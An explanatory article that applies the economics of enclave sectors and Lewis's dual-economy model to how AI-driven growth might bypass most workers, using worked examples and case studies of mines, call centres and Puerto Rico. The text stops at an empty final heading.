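# Enclave economies as a model for how AI-driven growth could exclude most people

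## What an enclave economy is, and how the idea is applied to AI

An enclave economy is a productive sector with few economic ties to the population around it, whose income mostly flows elsewhere. The usual examples are mines, oil fields and plantations. A company running a copper mine may import its machinery, hire its engineers abroad, send the ore out on its own railway and pay its profits to foreign shareholders. The country's exports rise, but life for people near the mine may change very little.

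Economists developed the idea of an enclave economy in the mid-twentieth century to explain why some countries exported a great deal but stayed poor. Several writers on artificial intelligence now describe a future with a similar structure, in which the AI sector grows quickly but needs little of most people's work, goods or spending. The AI sector here means the firms, machines, data centres, energy supply and AI systems that produce with AI.

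### Origins of the idea

The economist Hans Singer, who worked on poor countries' trade at the United Nations, gave the idea its classic form in his 1950 paper *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*. He argued that foreign-owned export facilities were economically outposts of the country that had paid for them, and belonged to the country around them only geographically. Because the profits and equipment orders went to the investing country, he said, most of the further spending that textbooks expected to occur near an investment took place there instead.

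Singer's paper is better known for a different thesis, that raw materials lose value over the long run relative to manufactured goods. Toye and Toye, in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, describe half a century of dispute over it and cite one estimate that puts the decline at only about one per cent a year. The enclave claim does not depend on that thesis, because a mine can sell its ore at high prices and still bring little benefit to the country around it. Singer did not deny that both sides gain from trade. In an essay for a World Bank collection by pioneers of development economics, he explained that he had wanted to know who got the gains, and that his paper implied that exports should be judged by how much of their value a country keeps.

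Latin American writers of the dependency school, who traced their countries' weakness to their place in the world economy, adopted the term "enclave" in the 1960s. The best-known account is a 1969 book by the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto. It divides the export economies of the nineteenth century into enclaves and economies under national control. According to Archetti, Cammack and Roberts (1987), in *Dependency and Development*, Cardoso and Faletto defined an enclave by foreign ownership, regardless of how physically separate it was from the country around it. An extract from the book in the Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana explains that enclaves usually formed when production came to require large amounts of capital and specialised knowledge that local producers could not match, and outsiders took direct control. A local ruling group then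 needed enough power at home to negotiate with the companies over the terms of extraction.

If an enclave must be foreign-owned, American AI firms cannot form one inside the United States, whatever happens to American workers. They can if an enclave only needs weak ties to the rest of the economy, which is the definition the argument about AI relies on. The distinction hardly matters for most other countries. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries with no developer of the most advanced AI to tax or regulate. Any AI sector in those countries would be foreign-owned as well as weakly tied to the local economy.

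### Linkages and leakage

The economist Albert Hirschman used the term "linkage" for a channel through which one sector's activity creates income elsewhere. A backward linkage comes from the sector's purchases, as when a mine buys timber from a local sawmill. A forward linkage comes from the use of its output, as when a smelter opens to process the mine's ore.

Hirschman devised these two linkages with factories in mind. His *A Dissenter's Confession* describes two more that came later, when economists applied the idea to countries that lived by exporting raw materials. A consumption linkage arises when people spend income earned in the export sector. At first they buy imported consumer goods, and in time local producers may replace those imports. A fiscal linkage arises when the state taxes the new incomes and invests the money elsewhere in the economy. It can tax them directly, through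 royalties and export duties, or indirectly, through tariffs on the imports that the export earnings pay for.

Hirschman used a stricter definition of a linkage than the one above, counting only cases where an existing activity created pressure for somebody to start a new one. If a miner drinks at a bar that was already there, the owner earns income, but Hirschman would not count this as a linkage. The looser definition is more useful for asking who gets paid, while the stricter one matters for a region's long-run prospects, since new businesses can keep a town going after its mine closes.

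Leakage is the part of a sector's revenue that leaves the place or population under study. Horesh's *Where have all the Linkages Gone?* describes leakage from Ghana's mines, where profits and the savings that foreign staff sent home may have made up more than a third of gross export earnings. European staff received about 19% of the mines' wage bill in 1960, most of which they sent home or spent on imported luxuries.

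Hirschman expected taxation to make up for some of this. Foreign companies have few allies in the country, so the state should find them easy to tax, and fiscal linkages should be strongest where the other linkages are missing. Horesh checked this against Ghana and found the reverse. In 1960, taxes of all kinds took about 7% of the value of mineral exports, compared with more than 30% for cocoa, which small farmers grew. Per person employed, the two industries paid about the same. These figures cover only one country in one year, but they are a reason not to assume that a rich, isolated sector will be heavily taxed.

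### Why GDP can soar while incomes barely move

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces inside its borders, whoever owns the means of production. Gross national income (GNI) measures what its residents receive. Statisticians calculate GNI by subtracting from GDP the wages, interest and profits paid to people abroad and adding those received from abroad. A foreign-owned mine raises GDP by all the value it adds, but raises GNI only by the part that residents receive. Household income is narrower still, because GNI includes the profits that resident companies keep. GNI also doesn't show how many residents share in the rest.

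The same gap can open inside one country. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *The Appalachianization of America's Economy* follows a gas-producing region of Appalachia where personal income fell from 100% of the region's GDP to 64%. Over the same period, mining, which includes gas extraction, grew to more than a third of that GDP. These figures are roughly what one would see if almost none of the income from the gas wells had reached residents. If a region produces 64 and its residents receive 64, adding wells that produce another 36, none of which reaches residents, lowers the ratio from 100% to 64%. The figures do not show that anyone became poorer, only that output grew much faster than local incomes.

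The institute's Sean O'Leary argues in *Appalachianization update* that the boom in AI and data centres is beginning to do the same to the United States as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because gas profits left Appalachia, whereas much of the profit from American AI goes to American owners and so still counts in American GNI. At the national scale, the gap would have to appear between owners and everyone else. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is a better measure of that.

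### A worked example

A hypothetical foreign-owned mine sells ore worth 100 a year. The table shows where that money goes, first with an ordinary workforce and then after the owners automate most of the local jobs.

| Where the money goes | Before automation | After automation | Stays in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported inputs | 25 | 25 | No |
| Local purchases | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Local wages | 15 | 3 | Yes |
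| Expatriate wages | 5 | 5 | No |
| Taxes and royalties | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Profits sent abroad | 35 | 47 | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | |
| **Retained locally** | **35** | **23** | |

For simplicity, suppose that the local suppliers import nothing and that the expatriates send all their pay home. Before automation the country retains 10 + 15 + 10 = 35, or 35% of the mine's sales. The effect on GDP is much larger. The mine's sales less its purchases come to 65, and the local suppliers add another 10, so GDP rises by 75 while GNI rises by 35. (Official GNI would rise by 40 if the expatriates stayed long enough to count as residents.)

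The 35 then circulates. People spend part of what they receive, and part of that spending reaches other local people, who spend in turn. If c is the share of income that people spend, and m the share of their spending that goes on imports, each unit of local income passes c(1 − m) to the next local recipient. The rounds add up to the local spending multiplier:

1 / (1 − c(1 − m))

With c = 0.8 and m = 0.5, each unit of local income generates another 0.4, so a first round of 35 is followed by rounds of 14, 5.6 and so on. The multiplier is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the total is about 58. The area loses money when residents buy imports as well as when the mine sends revenue elsewhere. In a place that makes hardly anything its people want to buy, m might be 0.8, which lowers the multiplier to 1.19 and the total to about 42.

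The formula assumes that the region has idle workers and spare capacity. Where workers and businesses are already busy, it overstates the mine's benefit to the region, because extra spending mostly pushes up prices. It also assumes that the government spends its revenue just as households would.

Suppose the owners now automate the mine. Local wages fall from 15 to 3, and the owners keep the 12 they save. The mine's contribution to GDP, before later rounds of spending, is still 75, but the amount retained in the region falls to 23. With a multiplier of 1.67, the wage cut of 12 reduces total local income by about 20, from about 58 to about 38.

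Growth does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the automated mine doubles in size and every line of the table doubles with it. The mine now contributes 150 to GDP, twice what it did before automation, and the country retains 46, up from 35. But local wages are only 6, less than half the 15 they were before automation.

The obvious remedy is to raise taxes on the original-sized mine from 10 to 22, which would bring the retained amount back to 35. But people would get the extra tax money only if the government passed it on. Profits are also easier to move than workers are. Singer quotes the economist Alfred Maizels on another leakage, the royalties and management fees that a local subsidiary pays to its parent company. If the mine's owners relabelled 20 of their profit as such fees, the mine's measured contribution to GDP would fall from 75 to 55. The country would retain the same 35 for the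 moment, but the state would have less profit left to tax.

### The argument applied to AI

The AI version applies the example of the automated mine to a much larger part of the economy. It rests on four premises, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. The AI sector needs little human labour.
2. It buys its inputs mostly from itself.
3. It does not depend on ordinary people's spending.
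4. Its income reaches few people through tax or ownership.

The labour premise matters most, because wages are how most people get a share of growth. In Arthur Lewis's 1954 model of development, the modern sector spreads its gains by hiring. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what might happen under artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do. In his model, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on as computing capacity expands, while people may keep some of the inessential work. So the premise does not require mass unemployment. People could still have jobs even if the economy would grow just as well without their work. The economist Anton Korinek means roughly this when he writes that labour might become "optional for the economy" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The relevant evidence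 is hiring and pay in the occupations that AI can already do, and what human work would pay once machines could do all of it.

An AI sector that designs its own chips, builds its own robots and generates its own power would have little reason to buy inputs from anyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers AI agents that trade with one another in markets that may be "permeable" or "impermeable" to the human economy. It recommends a good deal of insulation, so that a crash among the agents does not spread to people. In the enclave argument, such insulation is a concern because it could also keep the agents' income from reaching people. The paper does not treat permeability as something any single actor can set.

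Today's data centres are the most visible test of both premises. The think tank Brookings describes them as standalone facilities that bring a burst of construction work and then tax revenue, with few other local ties. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), however, estimates lasting local gains in employment and in the number of business establishments, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. A sealed enclave would not create those jobs, but the price rises show that a sector can also be tied to its neighbours by competing with them for power and housing, which most of them would not want. Data centres are also only one part of the AI sector, and the chips inside them and the profits from them mostly belong elsewhere.

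The premise about spending does not match how rich economies work now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay on how people might gradually lose influence over their institutions, puts consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and labour's share at around 60%. People are both the main suppliers and the main customers. The essay argues that if AI replaces their labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. Somebody else would then have to do the buying. That could be the owners, governments, or the AI sector itself, as in the economy run by and for machines that Korinek describes in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. The useful evidence is about who pays for AI now, and whether investment can keep an economy growing when household spending does not.

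Tax and ownership could still spread the gains, since people without wages could live well on public payments or dividends, as some citizens of oil states do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income had fallen to its lowest level on record. The economist Gregory Daco, whom the magazine cites, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom, so it is better evidence that income can shift from workers to owners than that AI has caused such a shift. How governments have used resource revenue and how widely shares are owned are more informative. Some writers also worry about an "intelligence curse", in which a state that no longer needs its people's work may lose interest in their welfare. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions,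 but calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Refuting any one of the premises is enough to undermine the case for full exclusion, but the result depends on which one fails. If the sector still needs workers, people keep wages and can threaten to strike. If it buys from outsiders, some of them can make a living as its suppliers. If tax or ownership spreads its income, people may live comfortably without having any bargaining power of their own. The sector's need for customers, however, does not itself give those customers an income. If the sector depends on ordinary people's spending but pays them nothing by any route, it runs short of buyers and stops growing, which would be a severe slump rather than an enclave.

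### Two differences from a mine

Unlike most mines, AI firms sell to the people around them, who get cheap advice, software and tuition even if they earn nothing from the sector. Local businesses can also use AI as an input, so the sector has from the start the forward linkage that most mines lack. But when households in a country without AI firms take out subscriptions, more of their spending goes on imports and less reaches their neighbours, though the subscriptions may well be good value. In the example above, a rise in the import share, m, from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the multiplier from 1.67 to 1.47.

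A mine also usually brings new activity to an area, so the 35 it leaves behind is a gain, pollution and politics aside. AI may instead take over work that people already do. Suppose the firms in a town pay local bookkeepers 40 a year, then switch to an outside AI service that costs 10. The firms save 30 and the bookkeepers lose 40, so the town is down by 10. If the bookkeepers find other work that pays them more than 10 in total, the town as a whole comes out ahead, although they may still be much worse off than before. The result depends almost entirely on what the bookkeepers can earn next, which is hardly an issue when a mine opens on empty land.

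The contrast is one of degree, because the old enclaves displaced people too. Cardoso and Faletto described better-equipped foreigners pushing local producers to the margins. But Horesh found that traditional manufacturing in Ghana shrank only as a share of the economy between 1891 and 1911, while its absolute level held steady.

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are far more dramatic than what has happened so far. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) found in September that employment had not collapsed, but that AI appeared to be holding down wage growth, especially for the lowest-paid workers in jobs exposed to AI.

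## How a modern sector draws in workers, or fails to

The standard account of how a growing industry spreads its gains by hiring comes from the economist Arthur Lewis. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), he described what economists now call a dual economy, in which a high-productivity modern sector exists alongside a low-productivity residual sector where most people work. Lewis called these sectors "capitalist" and "subsistence".

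### Lewis's model

Lewis had in mind countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, which had far more people than their land and capital could employ productively. On a crowded family farm, some of the family could leave and the rest could grow just as much by working harder. There were also more dock porters, street traders and office messengers than the work required. Lewis called such a labour supply "unlimited", meaning that at the going wage more people wanted jobs than employers wanted to hire.

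A modern employer has to pay enough to draw people away from what they already do, so the wage depends on earnings in the residual sector. Lewis thought the gap was usually 30% or more, partly because towns cost more to live in. As long as surplus workers remain, employers can take on as many as they like without raising pay. They stop when one more worker would add less to output than he or she costs:

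marginal product of labour = wage

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker with the same number of machines. It falls as more people share the same equipment. When owners reinvest their profits in new machines, it rises, so they hire more people at the same wage, earn more profit and buy more machines. Eventually the surplus of workers runs out, so employers have to compete for labor and wages rise in both sectors. Economists call this the Lewis turning point.

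Suppose a machine costs 60 and the wage is 10 a year. The first worker on the machine adds 16 to yearly output, the second 14, the third 12, the fourth 10 and the fifth 8. The owner hires four. Yearly output is 52 and wages are 40, which leaves a profit of 12, enough to buy another machine after five years. If owners reinvest all their profit, the number of jobs doubles every five years. Suppose also that 40 people are available at a wage of 10. Starting from one machine, it takes about 17 years to reach the ten machines that employ them all. If owners keep buying machines after that, they must spread the same 40 people across more of them. With fourteen machines, there are fewer than three workers for each, and the wage settles at 12, which is what a third worker adds. Yearly profit per machine falls from 12 to 6.

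Before the turning point, workers gain only by moving to a better-paid job, and owners take nearly all the other gains. Lewis defended this because profits paid for investment. But it means an industry can become extremely productive without paying its workers any more. In Lewis's example, sugar output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years, yet sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks, because their pay depended on the little they could have earned growing food. Foreign buyers got the benefit through cheaper sugar.

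Even the turning point may not help a single country much. Lewis argued that once wages rise in one country, owners can invest in another that still has surplus labour, or bring in workers from there. He expected that wages would not rise in any of the tropical countries competing for the same foreign capital until they could rise in all of them.

### When profits buy machines that replace workers

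Lewis knew the objection that machinery could reduce employment, which David Ricardo had admitted in the nineteenth century and Karl Marx had made central to his theory. He rejected it on empirical grounds, because investment had so far shrunk the pool of surplus workers and economists had therefore lost interest in the theoretical possibility. He also assumed that new technical knowledge in the modern sector, even the labour-saving kind, would raise profits and employment together. Lewis left out a modern sector that grows without hiring because he thought history had ruled it out, but such a sector is consistent with the rest of his reasoning.

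Suppose owners can also buy a self-running machine that costs the same 60, needs no workers and makes 20 a year. It produces less than the ordinary machine but earns more profit, so they choose it. The table compares two economies that each begin with one machine and reinvest all profits, assuming that owners can sell whatever they make.

| | Ordinary machines | Self-running machines |
|---|---|---|
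| Yearly output per machine | 52 | 20 |
| Workers per machine | 4 | 0 |
| Yearly profit per machine | 12 | 20 |
| Years for a machine to pay for another | 5 | 3 |
| **After 15 years:** machines | 8 | 32 |
| Output | 416 | 640 |
| Wages | 320 | 0 |
| Profit | 96 | 640 |

After 15 years, the economy with ordinary machines employs 32 of its 40 surplus workers and is about two years from hiring the rest. The economy with self-running machines produces 50% more but employs nobody. All 40 people remain available at a wage of 10 however large the sector grows, so this economy never reaches the turning point.

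For roughly the first ten years, the self-running machines also leave the country with less output. Owners prefer them because they save wages of 40 per machine, but surplus workers would have produced almost nothing elsewhere, so the country saves very little by not employing them. Lewis made the same point about foreign trade, arguing that where labour is in surplus, the wage overstates what the country gives up by employing it.

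In *Dualism Revisited*, Singer (1975) described inequalities within developing countries as persistent and growing. He linked them to unequal command of science and technology between countries and to the rising amount of capital that modern technology required. His earlier complaint about enclaves had instead concerned where the profits and equipment orders went. Even a modern sector owned entirely by locals could hire few people if its technology needed few workers.

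A modern sector can even reduce employment elsewhere. Lewis's retrospective essay *Development Economics in the 1950s* gives the example of Jamaican bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The bauxite industry could pay at least three times as much as other industries. Its wages pushed up pay in industries that could not afford the increase, and those industries then employed fewer people. An AI sector that hired a few specialists at very high salaries might have a similar effect, but only if other employers felt they had to match those salaries.

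### The United States as a dual economy

In *The American Dual Economy* (2015), the economic historian Peter Temin applied Lewis's model to the United States, a rich country that was losing industrial jobs. He placed about 30% of Americans in a sector of finance, technology and electronics, where incomes had grown, and the other 70% in a low-wage sector, where they had stagnated. Temin used a college degree as a stand-in for membership of the upper sector, and roughly 30% of Americans had one. The figure is therefore a convenient dividing line, not evidence that the economy splits cleanly there.

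In Temin's version, people move from the low-wage sector to the upper one through education. The upper sector needs physical capital, as in Lewis, but also human capital (what people gain from education) and social capital (the trust and contacts that help them find jobs). Temin argued that people in the upper sector had largely given up on good public schools, and that racial politics made this easier because public debate treated the low-wage sector as black when most people in it were white. The upper sector can then prosper for decades without drawing in many people from the low-wage sector.

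Bad schools, unlike machines that need no operator, are a barrier that a government can remove. But better schools only help workers enter the upper sector if employers there still want graduates. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) summarises two studies of Latin America which find that educated workers are more exposed to AI than others. Exposure means that AI could affect the tasks in a job, for better or worse, so this does not show that degrees will lose their value. It does make education a less certain route into the upper sector than it was in Temin's account.

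### The model in reverse

If AI replaces people who already work in the modern sector, Lewis's process runs backwards. Imports offer some precedent. Lewis thought that cheap imported cloth had wrecked much of India's cotton industry in the early nineteenth century, and that in countries with surplus labour such imports could only enlarge the surplus. In his later essay he summarised the dependency school's argument that imports push displaced workers back into the subsistence sector. He found this account reasonable for most tropical colonies before 1950, but he couldn't see why the same thing had to happen in an independent country.

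People who return to the residual sector can also lower the incomes of those who never left. Suppose 60 people in that sector share an output of 480, or 8 each, and modern employers pay a quarter more, or 10. Twenty people then lose modern jobs and join the residual sector. If the land is full and total output stays at 480, each of the 80 people there now gets 6. Modern employers can then find workers for 7.5, which is still a quarter more, so pay also falls for people who kept their modern jobs.

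The lower wage brings back some hiring. At 7.5, an ordinary machine from the earlier example employs five people and earns its owner 22.5, more than the 20 from a self-running machine. But if self-running machines improve until each earns 30, owners will hire again only at a wage below 6. Displaced workers might therefore find modern jobs again, but at pay that falls as the machines improve.

### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

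Montes-Rojas and colleagues study this reverse movement in a model of a typical Latin American economy. About half its workers are informal, which in practice means they have no legal protection or social insurance. Formal firms use physical capital, formal workers and imported AI to make goods the country can trade abroad. Informal firms use only labour, with diminishing returns, and sell within the country. Workers can move freely between the two, so both pay the same wage. The country can borrow abroad at an interest rate that rises with its debt.

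The authors then make imported AI 1% cheaper and follow what happens over five years. The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal labour, written σ. It measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative price changes:

AI per worker = constant × (wage / price of AI)^σ

With σ at 1.5, a 1% fall in the price of AI leads firms to use about 1.5% more of it per worker if the wage stays the same, so their spending on AI per worker rises by about 0.5%. Formal firms in the model always spend 60% of their revenue on AI and labour together, so a larger share for AI leaves less for wages. With σ at 0.8, firms use only about 0.8% more AI per worker and spend slightly less on it, which leaves more for wages. At 1, the shares do not change. With revenue and wages held fixed, cheaper AI therefore reduces formal jobs when σ is above 1 and increases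 them when it is below 1.

Revenue and wages do not stay fixed, though. Cheaper AI lets formal firms produce and invest more, which creates some demand for workers even when AI is a fairly good substitute for them. In the full model, formal employment starts to fall only when σ exceeds about 1.35. If consumers switch easily between formal and informal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If they want the two in fairly fixed proportions, formal employment can fall at lower values of σ, because extra demand for informal services pushes up wages across the economy.

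| Total effect over five years, multiplied by 1,000 | σ = 1.5 (AI replaces workers more easily) | σ = 0.8 (AI makes workers more useful) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Informal work and wages rise in both cases, so an increase in informal jobs doesn't by itself show that AI has pushed people out of formal ones. The wage result is more hopeful than the arithmetic of the shared 480, because people with higher incomes buy more informal services and pay more for them. But the effects are tiny, and the model's method suits small changes around a stable economy, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI became a hundred times cheaper.

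The model also assumes a single wage, so people who leave the modern sector lose no pay. With the pay gap that Lewis described, they would usually lose 23% or more. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot show whether displaced workers end up worse off, because it has only one representative household. They report a harsher result when firms shift towards AI without any fall in its price. If AI substitutes easily for workers, formal employment then drops sharply and foreign debt rises. AI that learns to do more of a job may be closer to this shift than to a price cut.

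Nobody has directly estimated σ for AI in Latin America. The paper's range of 0.8 to 1.6 is inferred from studies of which jobs are exposed to AI, and it allows either outcome. The paper also cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, but those concern ordinary machinery. σ is also likely to change as AI improves. A tool that drafts replies for a call-centre worker makes that worker more useful, but a later version may handle the call alone.

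### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are a good place to look for the reverse movement, out of the modern sector, because AI can already do much of their work and they have been one of the more reliable ways into formal office jobs in poorer countries. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing.

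Few of the workers who move on do better. Revelio Labs finds that 10.8% of movers in the middle-income countries it studied reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, so at least half the movers have not dropped into street trading or farm work. The headline figures do not divide the remaining two-fifths between formal and informal jobs. They also leave out the people Lewis's process depends on, those who would have joined a call centre a few years ago and now never get the chance.

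Contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an unrealistic goal, since the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and the new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025. He also points out that an industry's total employment cannot show how many people it would have hired without AI.

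Both sets of figures can be right. Global employment can shrink while the remaining work moves to cheaper countries, and AI may speed up that move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) in May that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language does. AI would then be helping Lewis's process along in Manila, partly at the expense of workers in rich countries. This would last only as long as a Filipino worker with AI costs less than AI alone for the same quality of service. The two sets of figures also cover different periods. The Philippine figures stop at the end of 2025, and Revelio's latest quarter shows the steepest fall so far.

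Continued hiring is also weaker evidence of growth than it sounds, because a shrinking occupation can still advertise many jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, yet it expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Lewis's process depends on total employment growing fast enough to take in people from outside the sector, which it still does in the Philippines but no longer does worldwide.

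### If the sector never needs workers

In Lewis's model, the modern sector needs workers from the start to run its machines. Today's AI sector also employs people, but a future one that did not could keep growing without ever making labour scarce.

How much people lost would depend on whether they already worked in the modern sector. In a country where most people farm or trade on a small scale, an AI sector that never hired might leave their incomes roughly unchanged, but they would lose a way out of poverty, as young people do when call centres stop recruiting. In a rich country, most people already work in the modern sector, so their incomes could fall much further, and the residual sector would have to take in many more newcomers relative to its size.

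Lewis described ways for people outside the modern sector to gain without working in it. If the sector needs their food, its growth raises the price they get, but a sector that grows its own food, which Lewis called "self-contained", creates no demand for anything they sell as it expands. They also gain if their work becomes more productive. This may be the best prospect AI offers them, since farmers and shopkeepers can use cheap AI advice even if the AI sector needs nothing from them. Lewis noted that prices fall when all farmers produce more, but that the farmers still gain because they eat most of what they grow. Translators who all use the same AI tool lack this protection because they sell their work rather than consume it.

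Needing labour also gave employers political interests, some of them harmful. Lewis wrote that plantation owners benefited from keeping nearby farmers poor, because that kept wages down. He also wrote that colonial powers in Africa had taken land and imposed taxes to push people into wage work. The owners of an AI sector that needed no workers would have no reason to do this, but they would also have less reason to pay for training. Lewis was confident that capitalists or their governments would soon provide training, because a shortage of skills held up their own expansion. Temin, however, thought that America's upper sector had let the public schools decline even while it still needed graduates.

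## What mines, oil fields and plantations did for the people around them

Lewis expected employers who ran short of skilled workers to get more people trained. Mines, oil fields and plantations are a good test of this, because they often operate for decades beside people whom their owners can largely ignore. Economists have measured how several of them affected local jobs, incomes and schooling. The clearest gains went to people whose labour a company needed, directly or through its suppliers.

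### Jobs compared with output

Ghana's gold industry has provided a much larger share of the country's output than of its jobs. *Linkages in Ghana's Gold Mining Industry* (Bloch and Owusu, 2012) gives figures from the country's Minerals Commission for 2009, when mining made up 5.8% of GDP, nearly all of it from gold, and the gold industry employed 17,332 people. Ghana had roughly ten million workers at the time, so fewer than one in 500 worked for the gold companies. Output per gold worker was about 30 times the average for all Ghanaian workers.

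The same figures show what happened to jobs as the industry grew.

| Ghana's gold industry | 1995 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (million ounces) | 1.72 | 3.12 | +82% |
| All employees | 19,557 | 17,332 | −11% |
| Ghanaian junior staff | 17,141 | 13,701 | −20% |
| Ghanaian senior staff | 2,187 | 3,180 | +45% |
| Expatriate staff | 229 | 451 | +97% |

Output per employee doubled, from about 88 ounces a year to 180. The true increase is a little smaller, because total output includes gold from registered small-scale miners, whom the employment figures appear to leave out. Employment fell to 13,766 in 2005 and then recovered as companies invested in new mines, so expansion still created jobs, but far fewer per ounce. All the jobs lost between 1995 and 2009 were junior ones, while the numbers of senior Ghanaians and expatriates both rose.

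Bloch and Owusu cite an estimate that 50,000 to 200,000 people dig for gold in Ghana without a licence, three to twelve times the workforce of the large companies. Gold mining there is a dual economy within a single industry, in which the modern mines produce most of the recorded gold but employ a minority of the people who live by it.

### Local purchases at the Yanacocha mine

A mine that hires few people can still support many others by buying local supplies. Aragón and Rud (2013), in *Natural Resources and Local Communities*, tested this at Yanacocha, a large gold mine in northern Peru. They used annual household data from 1997 to 2006, during which the mine's owners changed their policy on buying local supplies. That change helps separate the effect of local buying from the effect of having a mine nearby.

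As the mine's demand for local inputs grew, real incomes rose in and around the market where it bought its supplies, but not elsewhere. The gains reached unskilled workers in jobs unrelated to mining, which matters because a modern mine is least likely to hire them.

The likely mechanism starts with the mine's owners ordering more from local businesses, which then need more staff. Other employers have to compete for the same people, so pay rises even for cooks and builders who never deal with the mine. Those people spend more, which raises the price of anything that has to be produced locally. Aragón and Rud did find higher local prices for such goods, which economists call nontradable because they can't be shipped in. Housing and haircuts are typical examples.

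Because of the price rises, not everyone gains. Suppose a cook's pay rises from 100 to 115, and half of what people in the town buy is nontradable and becomes 10% more expensive. The cost of living rises by 5%, which leaves the cook about 9.5% better off. A neighbour on a fixed pension ends up almost 5% worse off. The real income gains around Yanacocha already account for higher prices, but they are averages, so some people there may still have become worse off.

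The income gains suggest that labor near Yanacocha was scarcer than Lewis's model assumes, at least for these ten years. If enough people had moved there from poorer districts, employers would have met the extra demand mostly by hiring the newcomers, and local wages would have risen less.

### What counts as a local supplier

Peru's result depended on the mine's owners finding nearby businesses that could sell them something useful. People disagree about whether Ghana has such businesses. Ghana's central bank concluded in 2003 that the traditional mining industry had no links to suppliers or customers in the rest of the economy, and many Ghanaian critics still call gold an enclave. Bloch and Owusu think that description was once fair but that investment since the 1980s has made it outdated. They point to a cluster of suppliers and service companies that has grown near the mining companies'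 headquarters in eastern Accra, the capital.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a local supplier. Larsen and colleagues looked at who owned the suppliers. They found that the mines bought services such as security and laboratory testing from the Ghanaian subsidiaries of foreign companies, and machinery either from abroad or from international dealers with branches in Ghana. They concluded that the mines had very few links to local suppliers. Bloch and Owusu object that this leaves out what foreign-owned companies produce in Ghana.

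Neither definition measures how much income stays in Ghana. Suppose a mine buys a truck for 100 from an international dealer in Accra. The dealer pays 80 to the foreign manufacturer and 15 to Ghanaian mechanics, sales staff and landlords, and sends its profit of 5 abroad. Ghanaians receive 15, but counting by location puts the local purchase at 100 and counting by ownership puts it at zero. The income received could also differ across the country, since a mechanic in Accra may live far from the people whose land and water the mine affects.

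This makes it hard to say how far Ghanaian gold has stopped being an enclave. The longer 2011 version of the study by Bloch and Owusu draws on interviews with companies, officials and campaigners, and on data from the mining industry's association of supply managers. That is good evidence that suppliers exist and that mining companies use them. It doesn't show how much better off Ghanaians are as a result, because the study, unlike the research on Peru, doesn't compare mining areas with similar places that had no mine.

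### Growth without more jobs in Puerto Rico

Leakage through imported inputs also happens outside mining. Between the early 1950s and 1963, Puerto Rico went from depending on sugar to exporting many kinds of manufactured goods, helped by tax exemptions for outside investors and free access to the US market. Weisskoff and Wolff (1975) report in *Development And Trade Dependence* that between 1948 and 1963 GDP more than doubled and exports and investment nearly quadrupled, while employment stayed about the same.

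In *Linkages and Leakages* (1977), the same economists treated the island as an enclave economy. They examined whether a poor country industrialises by earning more from exports or by getting its own industries to buy more from one another. The two can differ widely because money spent on imported inputs never becomes local income, as with the mine in the first section. Economists call the imported share of a country's exports its backward participation in global value chains. Rosa Polanco's *Global Value Chain Participation and Key Industries* (2020) found that Puerto Rico's was among the highest anywhere in the earliest years studied.

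Even so, Weisskoff and Wolff found that income per head doubled. An economy can therefore become much richer even if it adds no jobs and imports most of what its factories use. Industry's share of output rose by half as agriculture's shrank, so many people probably moved from poorly paid farm work to better-paid work in factories and offices, the movement Lewis described. Average income does not show how evenly people shared the gain.

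Emigration also helped. Puerto Ricans are US citizens, and hundreds of thousands of them moved to the mainland in those years, so the population that the island's jobs had to support grew only slowly. Emigration might also help a country whose AI sector hired few people, if its citizens could work abroad, but it would help much less if AI had reduced the demand for workers everywhere.

### Why United Fruit built schools

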